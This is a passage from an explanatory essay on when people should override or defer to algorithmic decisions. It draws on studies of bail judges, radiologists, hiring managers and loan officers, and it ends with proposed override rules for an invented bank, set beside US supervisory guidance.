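Counting errors alone, passing the uncertain files to officers helps if they are wrong on less than 30% of them, which is the model's error rate on those files. The bank could easily miss this if it compared the officers with the model's overall error rate of 8%. Officers who err on 15% of the uncertain files would look worse than the model, even though they make half as many mistakes as it does on those files.

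To find out which row of the table applies, the bank could have officers decide 200 randomly chosen uncertain files and then review them all in full. If the review found 30 errors, the officers' error rate would be 15%, plus or minus about five percentage points, which is well below 30%. If it found 56 errors, or 28%, the margin would be about six points, and the bank would need a larger trial to tell whether the officers help.

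The bank's loss also depends on the kind of error. On the bank's earlier figures, refusing someone whose true risk of default is 6% forgoes an expected profit of €400, and lending to someone whose true risk is 30% loses an expected €2,000. Suppose the model's 300 errors are 250 such refusals and 50 such loans, which together cost the bank €200,000. If the officers are more lenient, their 150 errors might be 30 wrong refusals and 120 wrong approvals, which cost €252,000. The bank would then lose €52,000 more with the officers, even though they make half as many errors, and that excludes the cost of their time. At half an hour per file, the 1,000 cases would also take 500 of the 800 hours that the five officers work in a month, leaving much less time for the other refusals.

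A confidence cut-off also doesn't guarantee better decisions. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers predictors that are each well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the cases they rate at 70% turn out to be positive. It proves that any fixed rule for combining their probabilities into a yes or no will sometimes do worse than the least accurate predictor alone, unless the rule essentially always follows the same predictor. Another predictor can take over only the cases where the answer is obvious, and being very confident isn't enough. The theorem applies only to rules that use nothing but the probabilities, so a bank could still gain from a cut-off if it has measured its officers' errors on uncertain files.

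### A test of the rule with real people

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) measured both sides of the comparison in an online fact-checking experiment. Its 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements as true or false in the summer of 2024. They could search the web, and they saw the probability that OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned to each statement being true.

When GPT-4o put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while following the AI would have been no better than tossing a coin. When it was confident, people would have done better by agreeing with it. People and the AI were equally accurate when it put the probability at 33% or 69%. The best policy was therefore to give people the statements between those two values and let the AI decide the rest. The researchers predicted that this would produce 75.1% correct answers, against 73.3%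 for the AI alone and 67.3% for people without AI help. They then tested five policies on new participants, and each result was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction.

Most of the gain came from dividing the cases between people and AI. Within the uncertain range, showing people the AI's estimate added only about 0.3 percentage points compared with hiding it. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI's estimate was 50%, so confident advice made them check less.

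The right division soon changed. When Agarwal and colleagues recalculated it for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, people still received a substantial share of the statements, though a much smaller one than before. The best mixture of people and AI was only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They estimated this from the earlier data on people, without a new trial, but it suggests that the invented bank should recalculate its uncertain range whenever it changes the model, because the officers may no longer reduce errors there.

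### Whether people with AI beat the better of the two alone

Passing a case to a person is different from asking a person to decide with the AI's answer on the screen, as the invented bank's officers do for refusals. Most of the research is about the second arrangement. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, with 370 separate comparisons. They put the comparisons on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which is the difference in performance divided by the spread in the scores. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

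People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). An organisation that reports only the first comparison can show that its AI tool helps staff but overlook that the tool alone, or sometimes the staff alone, would have done better.

The results varied a great deal between experiments, and the most informative difference was whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments in the review shows both patterns with the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate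 alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as approving or refusing, showed a loss (*g* = −0.27). Tasks such as writing or making images showed a gain of 0.19, which could be due to chance. Explaining the AI's output or displaying its confidence made no significant difference on average. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 is too uncertain to support a conclusion.

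These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and the results are partly out of date because AI systems have improved greatly since then. If the pattern still holds, better AI increases the number of tasks where adding a person to the final decision reduces accuracy.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a radiology experiment that shows in detail why people fail to benefit from a better machine. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients in four setups, with or without an AI prediction and with or without the patient's clinical history. The paper is a 2026 revision, but its AI system dates from 2019. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with five experienced specialists, because most of the medical conditions have no definitive test.

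The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. So the radiologists had useful information to add but combined it badly with the AI's predictions.

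The researchers estimated that the radiologists gave a weight of 0.88 to their own reading and 0.26 to the AI's prediction. A perfect reasoner would give both a weight of 1. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, even though it came from the same X-ray they were looking at. If the same shadow looks suspicious to both, the AI's agreement adds less evidence than an independent opinion would.

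The study then applied a version of the deferral rule with three options: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. For each X-ray it chose the option that minimized *mV* + *C*, where *V* is the expected loss from wrong decisions, measured in missed diagnoses, *m* is the dollar cost of one missed diagnosis, and *C* is the cost of the reader's time ($10 for a radiologist and nothing for the AI). For one common X-ray finding, the AI decided almost every case when a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. When the cost was very high, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

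The fact-checking experiment led to a similar division of decisions but found a different problem. People gave the AI about the right weight but were too confident in their own judgement. An organisation that wants to train its staff needs to know which problem it has, because telling people to trust the AI more is poor advice if they already trust it enough. Both experiments support letting the invented bank's officers decide uncertain files without the model's estimate, at least until the bank has evidence that the estimate helps them.

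Some evidence on people who work with AI is more encouraging. In an online experiment by McLaughlin and Spiess, participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with different kinds of advice. The most successful advice came from an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow a recommendation only when they are unsure. People with this advice did better than both people alone and the best algorithm alone.

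The design of the older experiments may also have put people at a disadvantage. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 had told participants whether their answers were right. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions with no practice. Compared with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, people working with AI averaged *g* = 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, with averages of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

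Berger and colleagues call this a correlation. No experiment in the set varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, and few combined feedback with explanations. Loan officers would also find it hard to learn from feedback, because a borrower may take a year or more to default, and nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The invented bank could give its officers quicker feedback by sending them the credit-quality team's reviews of their own files. To tell whether officers' overrides improve on the model's recommendations, the bank would also need evidence about the overrides themselves.

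### The roles in one loan decision

Suppose the invented bank runs its trial, finds that the officers' mistakes on the 1,000 uncertain files cost less than the model's, and starts passing those files to the officers. Officers still confirm the remaining refusals, and software still makes the remaining approvals. An officer who receives an uncertain file will know that the estimate was near the 10% line, but not which side of it.

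The table below shows the division of roles for a single application. It does not cover how the bank approved the model. A veto here means the power to stop a step before it takes effect. The head of lending is the decision owner in every row, including those where software decides.

| Step | Recommends | Decides | Can veto | Must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the 10% line and the uncertain range | Credit-quality team | Head of lending | Chief risk officer | Loan officers and dashboard supervisor |
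| Gather facts | Software, which flags missing papers | Clerk, on whether the file is complete | Loan officer, who can send a file back | Applicant, if papers are missing |
| Estimate the risk of default | Nobody | Nobody: the scoring model calculates it | Loan officer who finds a wrong input | Credit-quality team, if an input was wrong |
| Sort the application | Scoring model, through its estimate | Software, under the head of lending's rule | Supervisor or loan officer, who can move a case to the uncertain group | Head of lending, through monthly totals |
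| Settle a clear approval | Scoring model | Software, under the head of lending's rule | Supervisor, until the money leaves | Applicant |
| Settle a clear refusal | Scoring model | Loan officer | Senior loan officer, until the letter goes | Applicant, including that software took part |
| Settle an uncertain case | Nobody | Loan officer, without the model's estimate | Senior loan officer, for large loans | Applicant and credit-quality team |
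| Hear an appeal | First loan officer, who explains the refusal | Officer who did not handle the case | Nobody | Applicant, first officer and credit-quality team |

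## Whether human overrides improve decisions

A person who overrides an AI system may correct a mistake or may spoil an output that was right. Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, *a* the cost of spoiling a right output, and *b* the cost of leaving a wrong one in place. On average an override saves *pb* and costs (1 − *p*)*a*, so it helps when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and people should override whenever they think the output is probably wrong. Often one mistake is worse. Suppose that wrongly granting a loan costs a lender four times as much as wrongly refusing one. A loan officer should then turn an approval into a refusal if *p* is above 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, because she is risking the cheaper mistake to avoid the more expensive one. She should turn a refusal into an approval only if *p* is above 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If she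 thinks a refusal is 60% likely to be wrong, she should let it stand, at least if only the lender's losses matter.

The same reasoning applies to many applications at once. Suppose the hypothetical bank shows its officers the model's recommendations on the 1,000 uncertain applications. The model gets 300 wrong, and the officers override 250 recommendations.

| Overrides that are right, out of 250 | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left |
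|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| 125 | 125 | 125 | 300 |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 350 |
| 75 (what random picking would give) | 75 | 175 | 400 |

The override rate is 25% in every row, so the bank can't learn from it whether the officers are helping. The officers in the third row override a third of the wrong recommendations and only about a fifth of the right ones, so they have some ability to tell them apart. But they still leave the bank with 50 more errors than the model would have made alone.

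The break-even point shifts a lot when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose a wrong approval is four times as bad as a wrong refusal. If all 250 overrides turned approvals into refusals, the officers would need to be right on just over 50 of them. If all 250 turned refusals into approvals, they would need to be right on more than 200.

### Bail judges against an algorithm

To fill in such a table with real figures, an organisation has to know which overrides were right. A bank can't know this about the applicants it refuses, because it never sees whether they would have repaid. Courts have the same gap in their records, because they can't see whether a defendant held in jail would have missed a court date.

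Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found a way around this for bail decisions, which determine whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Their paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025), covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city from October 2016 to March 2020. The law there gave bail judges a single aim, which was to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again.

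The city's algorithm added up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions. It recommended detention in the riskiest 16% of cases and release in the rest. Judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

A judge might override the algorithm only because she is more lenient than its designers, which doesn't make her a worse predictor. So the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the city had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants as the algorithm did would get the same result, however lenient she was, so any difference comes from whom she chose to release.

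Some of those low-scoring defendants had been in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how much misconduct they would have committed if released. The court's rota assigned judges to cases almost at random, so all the judges saw similar defendants, but some released far more of them than others. For defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The end of the line estimates the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had been released. They repeated this for a range of scores, which gave them the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

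The method assumes that that line continues straight. When the researchers instead ignored the rota and allowed for the best and worst that the detained defendants might have done, they could say only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The invented bank could use the method if it assigned files to officers at random, but with five officers it would have only five points to fit a line to.

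Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of people. They also estimate that about 69% of judges would have done better by releasing people at random, but this estimate is much less certain, with a 95% range of roughly 42% to 97%.

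The researchers also point out that 15.9% of the people the judges released committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released. If that estimate is right, the judges jailed people who were safer on average than those they released. Releasing everybody would still have increased misconduct, from about 13 in every 100 defendants to nearly 15, because the judges released only 83% of defendants.

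That algorithm was simple. When the judges were compared with a machine-learning model built from the same facts, the share who did worse rose to 95%.

### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Years of experience, politics, gender and a law degree did not clearly distinguish them from the other judges. Neither did how often they overrode the algorithm, so a cap on overrides would have restrained good and bad judges alike. Only a background in law enforcement mattered. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

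To compare behaviour, the researchers had to define that group loosely, as every judge whose probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Both groups gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm used. The difference between them came from private information, meaning anything a judge could see that the algorithm did not use.

The researchers tested this by training a model to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone, then comparing the judges' actual decisions with the predicted ones. The better judges did better than their predicted decisions, so the extra things they noticed were helping. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, and would have made fewer mistakes if they had responded to the algorithm's inputs in their usual way and ignored everything else in the file.

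The weaker judges were less willing than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. They also overreacted after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

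In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the weaker ones gave more weight to race. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, which seems fair for such a small survey, but it helps explain the main result. At the invented bank, an applicant's signed contract for a better job is useful private information, while an officer's dislike of how the applicant writes is also private but probably worthless.

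*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar finding from education. In a randomised trial by Schechtman and colleagues at Georgia State University, an algorithm flagged students who might need help. Roughly two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context that the algorithm didn't have.

An organisation could perhaps give override powers to its best people, but it would need a lot of data to identify them. Judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise, so the differences between judges are not just luck. But even with hundreds of cases per judge, most individual estimates were too imprecise to rely on.

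Angelova and colleagues also suggest giving the algorithm the facts that the better judges use. This would improve its recommendations and leave people with less to add. Current AI systems can read letters and case notes, so they can use some of the information that only a judge could take into account in 2016.

### Hiring managers, sentencing judges and child-welfare staff

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) found a similar result among managers at 15 firms that hired for a low-skilled service job, which suggests that the bail result is not peculiar to rushed judges. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and encouraged managers to use the ratings but did not require it. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager passed over an applicant for one with a lower rating, such as hiring a yellow over a green. Their data include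 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired with the test in use.

The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed, because turnover was the firms' big problem. The median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which might be paid training. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who left 6% to 7% sooner, or about a week sooner on a typical stay. The researchers also looked at people whom managers had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds whom managers had preferred to them. They stayed only 4% longer than preferred yellows, a difference that could be chance.

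Output per hour, which was available for about a quarter of workers, gives no sign that the managers were picking people who would leave sooner but work harder.

This is weaker evidence than the bail study. Nobody assigned managers to applicants at random, and the data don't record job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down looks as though she made an exception. The researchers found similar results when they looked only at pools with many green applicants, which partly addresses the problem of missing offers. They also warn against applying the result to skilled jobs. The managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to find out that they were wrong.

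The evidence from criminal sentencing is less clear. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines Virginia, where courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s to recommend keeping low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Offenders who just qualified for this recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations, and they seemed to use the scores less over time.

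Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing offenders eligible for a score with ineligible ones, before and after the change. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The judges' departures from the scores at least partly explain this, although some were deliberate and unrelated to predicting crime.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied child-welfare workers who screen calls to a child-abuse hotline with the help of a risk score. Some of the scores they saw were wrong. The workers were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

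The hotline workers noticed the faulty scores without being told which ones to distrust, which is encouraging. But overriding wrong outputs more often than right ones is not enough to reduce errors, since the officers who left 350 errors in the table at the start did that too. De-Arteaga and colleagues present the result as evidence against full automation where the machine's inputs may be faulty, and that is the best reading of it. It doesn't contradict the bail study, because the hotline workers were catching scores that misstated the risk, while the bail judges were mostly second-guessing scores that were working as intended.

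### When people accept wrong outputs

People make bad overrides, but they also leave wrong outputs in place. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports the mammogram experiment that the EDPS cites. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated scans on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

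*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that readers at every experience level rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was correct. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced readers and 45.5% among very experienced readers.

The AI was fictional, and a clinic might soon stop using a system that is wrong on 12 of 40 cases. A real one would probably make fewer errors for doctors to miss, but doctors may find it harder to stay alert for rarer errors.

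Experience may protect people against AI errors better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the markings reduced the share of "unremarkable" ratings from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers, while the share stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. With only 30 readings per group, this is weak evidence.

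A missed disease may be worse than these false alarms, because the AI gives the reader no mark to examine. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article in the trade publication AuntMinnie, reports an experiment in which radiologists' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had failed to flag a cancer. Eye tracking showed that the readers looked less often and for less time. So some of them never properly formed an opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's.

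People can even do worse than chance at choosing when to intervene. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an automated system were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. Officers who intervened this way would fall below the bottom row of the bank's table.

It's less clear that professionals are so suggestible in their ordinary work. Lee and colleagues tested this at a selective US university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models that were about equally accurate overall but put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the admissions officer. Showing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores were far apart.

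These officers were not deferring to the machine. The experiment can't show whether they were right to ignore the difference in scores, because there is no agreed correct decision about whom to admit. If a large change in the score makes no difference to the outcome, it may be unclear what the score is for. The university said it helps officers decide which files to read first.

The evidence from courts looks similar. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk scores in criminal justice and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges override them often, and there is little evidence about when overriding helps. Most of these tools use old-fashioned statistics, and people may not treat the fluent advice of a language model in the same way. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions the plausible but untested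 worry that confident prose makes automation bias worse.

### Effort and blame

One reason a trained person might leave an obvious mistake alone is that checking takes effort, which seems less worthwhile when the AI is usually right. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* illustrates this with a simple model. Suppose a correct hiring decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and the effort of checking an application properly subtracts *C*. She checks only if, given the AI's assessment, the candidate's chance of being good is between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.1, she checks candidates between 10% and 90% and accepts the AI's answer on the rest. A more accurate AI puts more candidates outside that range, so she checks fewer and accepts any mistakes the AI makes about the others.

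Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each. They had to pick the candidates with good mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua knew from an international skills survey. Some recruiters had no AI, and others had a tool they knew was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time.

Recruiters did better with any of the AI tools than with none, and best with the perfect one. But recruiters with the 75% tool did better than those with the 85% tool. The 75% group spent longer on each application and were less likely to follow the recommendation, and experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. The result is clear only on a ten-point measure that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. When decisions are counted as right or wrong, the difference is in the same direction but could be due to chance.

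The experiment shows that a better model can make its reviewers perform worse. This is another reason for an organisation to test its reviewers again after an upgrade, but not a reason to buy worse AI.

The other reason is that people want to avoid blame. The threshold at the start of this section depends on how much each kind of mistake harms the organisation, but the person deciding also considers how much she will be blamed for it. Suppose a loan officer gets into nine times as much trouble for a wrong override as for wrongly accepting a recommendation. Her personal threshold is then 9/(9 + 1), so she will override only when she is at least 90% sure the recommendation is wrong, whatever would be best for the bank. The Polish counsellors were in a similar position, because they had to justify every change of profile but did not have to justify accepting one.

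In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied a policy change in Kentucky that separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of new information unusually well. Bail judges there already received risk scores. In June 2011 the state kept the scores the same but added a recommendation not to demand money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. If judges had used the tool only for information, their decisions should not have changed, but lenient decisions for these defendants rose by about 50%.

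Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant went on to commit a violent crime, the recommendation would shift part of the blame from the judge to the legislators who had written the policy. No one measured the judges' fear of blame directly, so some may simply have found the recommendation convenient. But judges interviewed in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended, which supports Albright's explanation.

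This kind of cover from blame can be useful. If judges jail too many people because only mistaken releases get them into the newspapers, a recommendation to release may bring their decisions closer to what the law requires. But judges get the same cover when they follow a bad recommendation. Dratsch suggested to RSNA, the North American radiology society, that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. That seems right only if users expect to answer for wrongly accepting recommendations as well as for wrongly overriding them.

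### Mercy, fairness and the chance to be heard

So far an override has counted as good if it made the decision more accurate. Many people would say accuracy is the wrong test for a judge, who may have reasons to override a prediction even when she fully believes it.

The strength of this defence depends on the purpose of the decision. It is weak for the bail judges, because the law required them to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether the judges were pursuing other aims anyway, such as preventing violent crime or sparing certain kinds of defendant. The results hardly changed when the researchers counted only violent offences, and at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in each group examined by race, age, education and charge.

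Sentencing is different because judges may also consider punishment, deterrence and how much someone is to blame. These considerations can conflict with predicted risk. Young people get higher risk scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia introduced risk scores, young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Anyone who judged these decisions only by reoffending would count much of that difference as human error.

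In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, there would have been less incarceration overall but longer sentences for young people. People can reasonably disagree about whether the judges struck the right balance, and more data on reoffending won't resolve that disagreement because it's about values.

Fairness is a weaker general argument for discretion, because the evidence is mixed. Lee and colleagues cite research by Cheng and colleagues on child-abuse hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The algorithm alone would have sent Black and white children's cases forward for investigation at rates 20% apart, and the workers' judgement cut that gap to 9%. In the bail study, about a third of judges treated white and non-white defendants more equally than the algorithm would have, and the more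 accurate judges also tended to be fairer.

In Kentucky, however, the new recommendation widened the gap in leniency between Black and white defendants with the same scores. According to Albright, this was mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. In the Virginia courts where scores had the most influence, judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. An organisation that defends overrides as fairer should therefore be able to show that its own staff's overrides make decisions fairer.

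A person may also deserve a hearing even if it doesn't make the decision more accurate. This seems right for a decision as serious as jailing someone, and a hearing is a sham unless the listener has the power to change the result. But the power to override doesn't guarantee that anyone listens. The bail judges had full discretion, yet they usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing began. The defendant appeared by video from the jail, the judge typically asked no questions, and the hearing was generally over in less than five minutes.

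Mercy can change the threshold for an override by changing how serious each error is considered to be, without changing the probability. A judge who thinks that needlessly jailing a 19-year-old is worse than needlessly jailing a 40-year-old should override a recommendation to jail the 19-year-old at a lower value of *p*. She can do this while agreeing with every score. But she needs the authority to decide how serious each error is, which a sentencing judge has by law. At the invented bank, that authority belongs to the head of lending, who set the 10% line, so an officer who lends to a likely defaulter out of sympathy is replacing her judgment with his own. The loan may not help the applicant either, since a customer who defaults still owes the money.

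## Writing override rules and checking that people use them

Suppose one loan officer at the invented bank overrules the model because she has seen an applicant's signed contract for a better job, and another overrules it because he feels sorry for an applicant. The bank records both decisions as approvals of someone above the 10% line. Without override rules, the bank can't tell the two apart, and neither officer can know beforehand whether the bank will support the decision.

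### Who may override, and for what reasons

A rule should name the jobs with the power to override and the largest loan each may decide. If it names nobody, cautious staff will assume they can't override, and a local manager can ban overrides informally, as some managers did in Poland. A rule that covers everyone lets a salesperson on commission approve his own customers.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, groups overrides into three types by reason in *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007), a chapter of its manual for examiners. An override is informational when the bank learns something that the scoring process left out, such as the job contract. A policy override applies a special rule that management has already made for certain applications. An intuitional override rests on someone's judgement alone.

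The bail study gives a bank reason to treat these differently, because the things judges noticed that weren't in the algorithm's inputs helped only when they were relevant to the risk. But banning intuition outright would go too far, since an experienced officer may sense fraud before she can explain why. The rule could let her hold the file for a few days while she looks for evidence, but not decide it on a hunch.

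The rules should forbid some reasons for an override, including sympathy, sales targets, disagreement with the 10% line, and legally protected characteristics such as race and sex. An officer who thinks the line is too strict should tell the head of lending instead of overriding the model, because otherwise each officer ends up applying their own threshold.

The rule also needs triggers that send a case to a person even if nobody has doubts about it. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that alerts an operator when official income records conflict with what a claimant declared. Triggers matter most for decisions that nobody normally reviews, such as the invented bank's automatic approvals.

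### Records, time and second opinions

A loan officer who overrides the model should record its output, her reason for overriding it and the document that supports her reason. Without that record, anyone who reviews the loan after a default will know how it turned out but not what the officer knew, and will probably judge her too harshly.

To avoid making agreement the easy choice, as it was in Poland, the bank could also ask officers to write one line whenever they confirm a refusal, stating the strongest fact in the applicant's favour. They would have to open the file to do this, unless they had an AI assistant write the line.

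Time is the part most likely to be promised but not provided. On the earlier figures, the invented bank's five officers work 800 hours a month and spend 500 of them on the 1,000 uncertain applications. If half of those applications are on each side of the 10% line, the officers have 300 hours left for 2,500 clear refusals, or about seven minutes each. If the bank promised ten minutes per refusal, the officers would need about 417 hours, so it would have to hire a sixth officer or send fewer uncertain cases to people.

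For large or irreversible decisions, the rule can require a second person to agree. The EDPS describes a sequential version of this "four-eyes" check, in which the second person reviews the first person's decision, and a parallel version, in which both decide without seeing each other's answer. If two officers each catch 75% of wrong outputs and their mistakes are unrelated, about 6% of wrong outputs get past both. The benefit shrinks if the second officer mostly trusts the first, or if the model's recommendation misleads both in the same way. Requiring a second signature only for overrides also makes overriding harder, so the bank might send a random sample of confirmations to a second officer too.

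When two officers disagree, the file should go to a named person, with a deadline. Otherwise it may sit in a queue, or the more senior officer may win by waiting. The rule should also specify when overriding individual cases is no longer enough and someone must suspend the system. With a fixed trigger, such as five overrides in a day for the same data error, a junior employee doesn't have to argue for a shutdown on her own.

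Finally, staff need protection when a reasonable override turns out badly. If a loan officer correctly judges that each of her applicants has a 5% risk of default, about one in twenty will still default. If each default counts against her, she will stop overriding. The EDPS says an error should lead to an analysis of its causes, including the design of the system. This protection shouldn't cover an officer who used a forbidden reason or kept no record.

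### Rules in banks, courts and hospitals

US bank supervisors have detailed expectations about overrides of credit scores. They call it a low-side override when a lender approves someone who failed the cut-off, and a high-side override when it refuses someone who passed. In its chapter on scoring, the FDIC tells examiners to expect banks to use "considerable caution" in overriding a scoring system that works well, and says a high volume of overrides is "equivalent to having no cut-off score". It accepts that overrides may rise temporarily while a bank gains confidence in a new system.

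The FDIC also treats a very low number of exceptions to lending policy as a warning sign, because the policy may be too vague for anything to count as an exception. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. Its handbook for examiners, *Credit Card Lending*, says a decision to override suggests that the model may lack important information. The handbook also reports that banks generally set limits on both kinds of override and typically track results by reason, sales channel, analyst and score band.

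Another handbook, the OCC's *Fair Lending*, tells examiners to look for overrides that could hide discrimination. Warning signs include having several criteria for overriding but no guidance on which matters most, and often recording the reason as "other" or "miscellaneous". Examiners also check whether a reason used to approve one applicant would have applied equally to someone from a protected group with a score at least as good.

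The warning about "other" is sensible, but without that option staff may pick a misleading reason, as happened with homelessness in Poland. A bank would learn more by keeping "other", requiring a written explanation and adding a new code when the same explanation keeps appearing.

These documents are guidance for examiners, and supervisors have recently loosened the wider framework. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the main 2011 guidance on models, as well as 1997 guidance that told banks to review the performance of overrides. The replacement sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative AI and AI agents. The two handbooks on credit cards and fair lending are not on the list of withdrawn documents.

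US courts that use risk scores before trial often combine the score with the seriousness of the charge in a grid. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Justice Department, sees an advantage in having "a clear preferred outcome for each cell", which also makes it obvious when a judge has departed from the grid. A local policy published by California Courts (2024) uses the grid only to guide the conditions of release. Judges may consider the score when deciding whether to detain someone, but "Detention is not included in the matrix", because statute and court rules determine who is eligible for detention.

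Many places also write exceptions into the grid in advance. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Condition Matrix* gives the example of a rule that tells judges to consider closer supervision for people charged with certain serious violent offences, "regardless of the person's PSA scores" (the PSA is a widely used risk tool). The FDIC would call this a policy override. It treats similar defendants more consistently than leaving each judge to react to the charge, but it may discard useful predictions about people whose risk is lower than their charge suggests.

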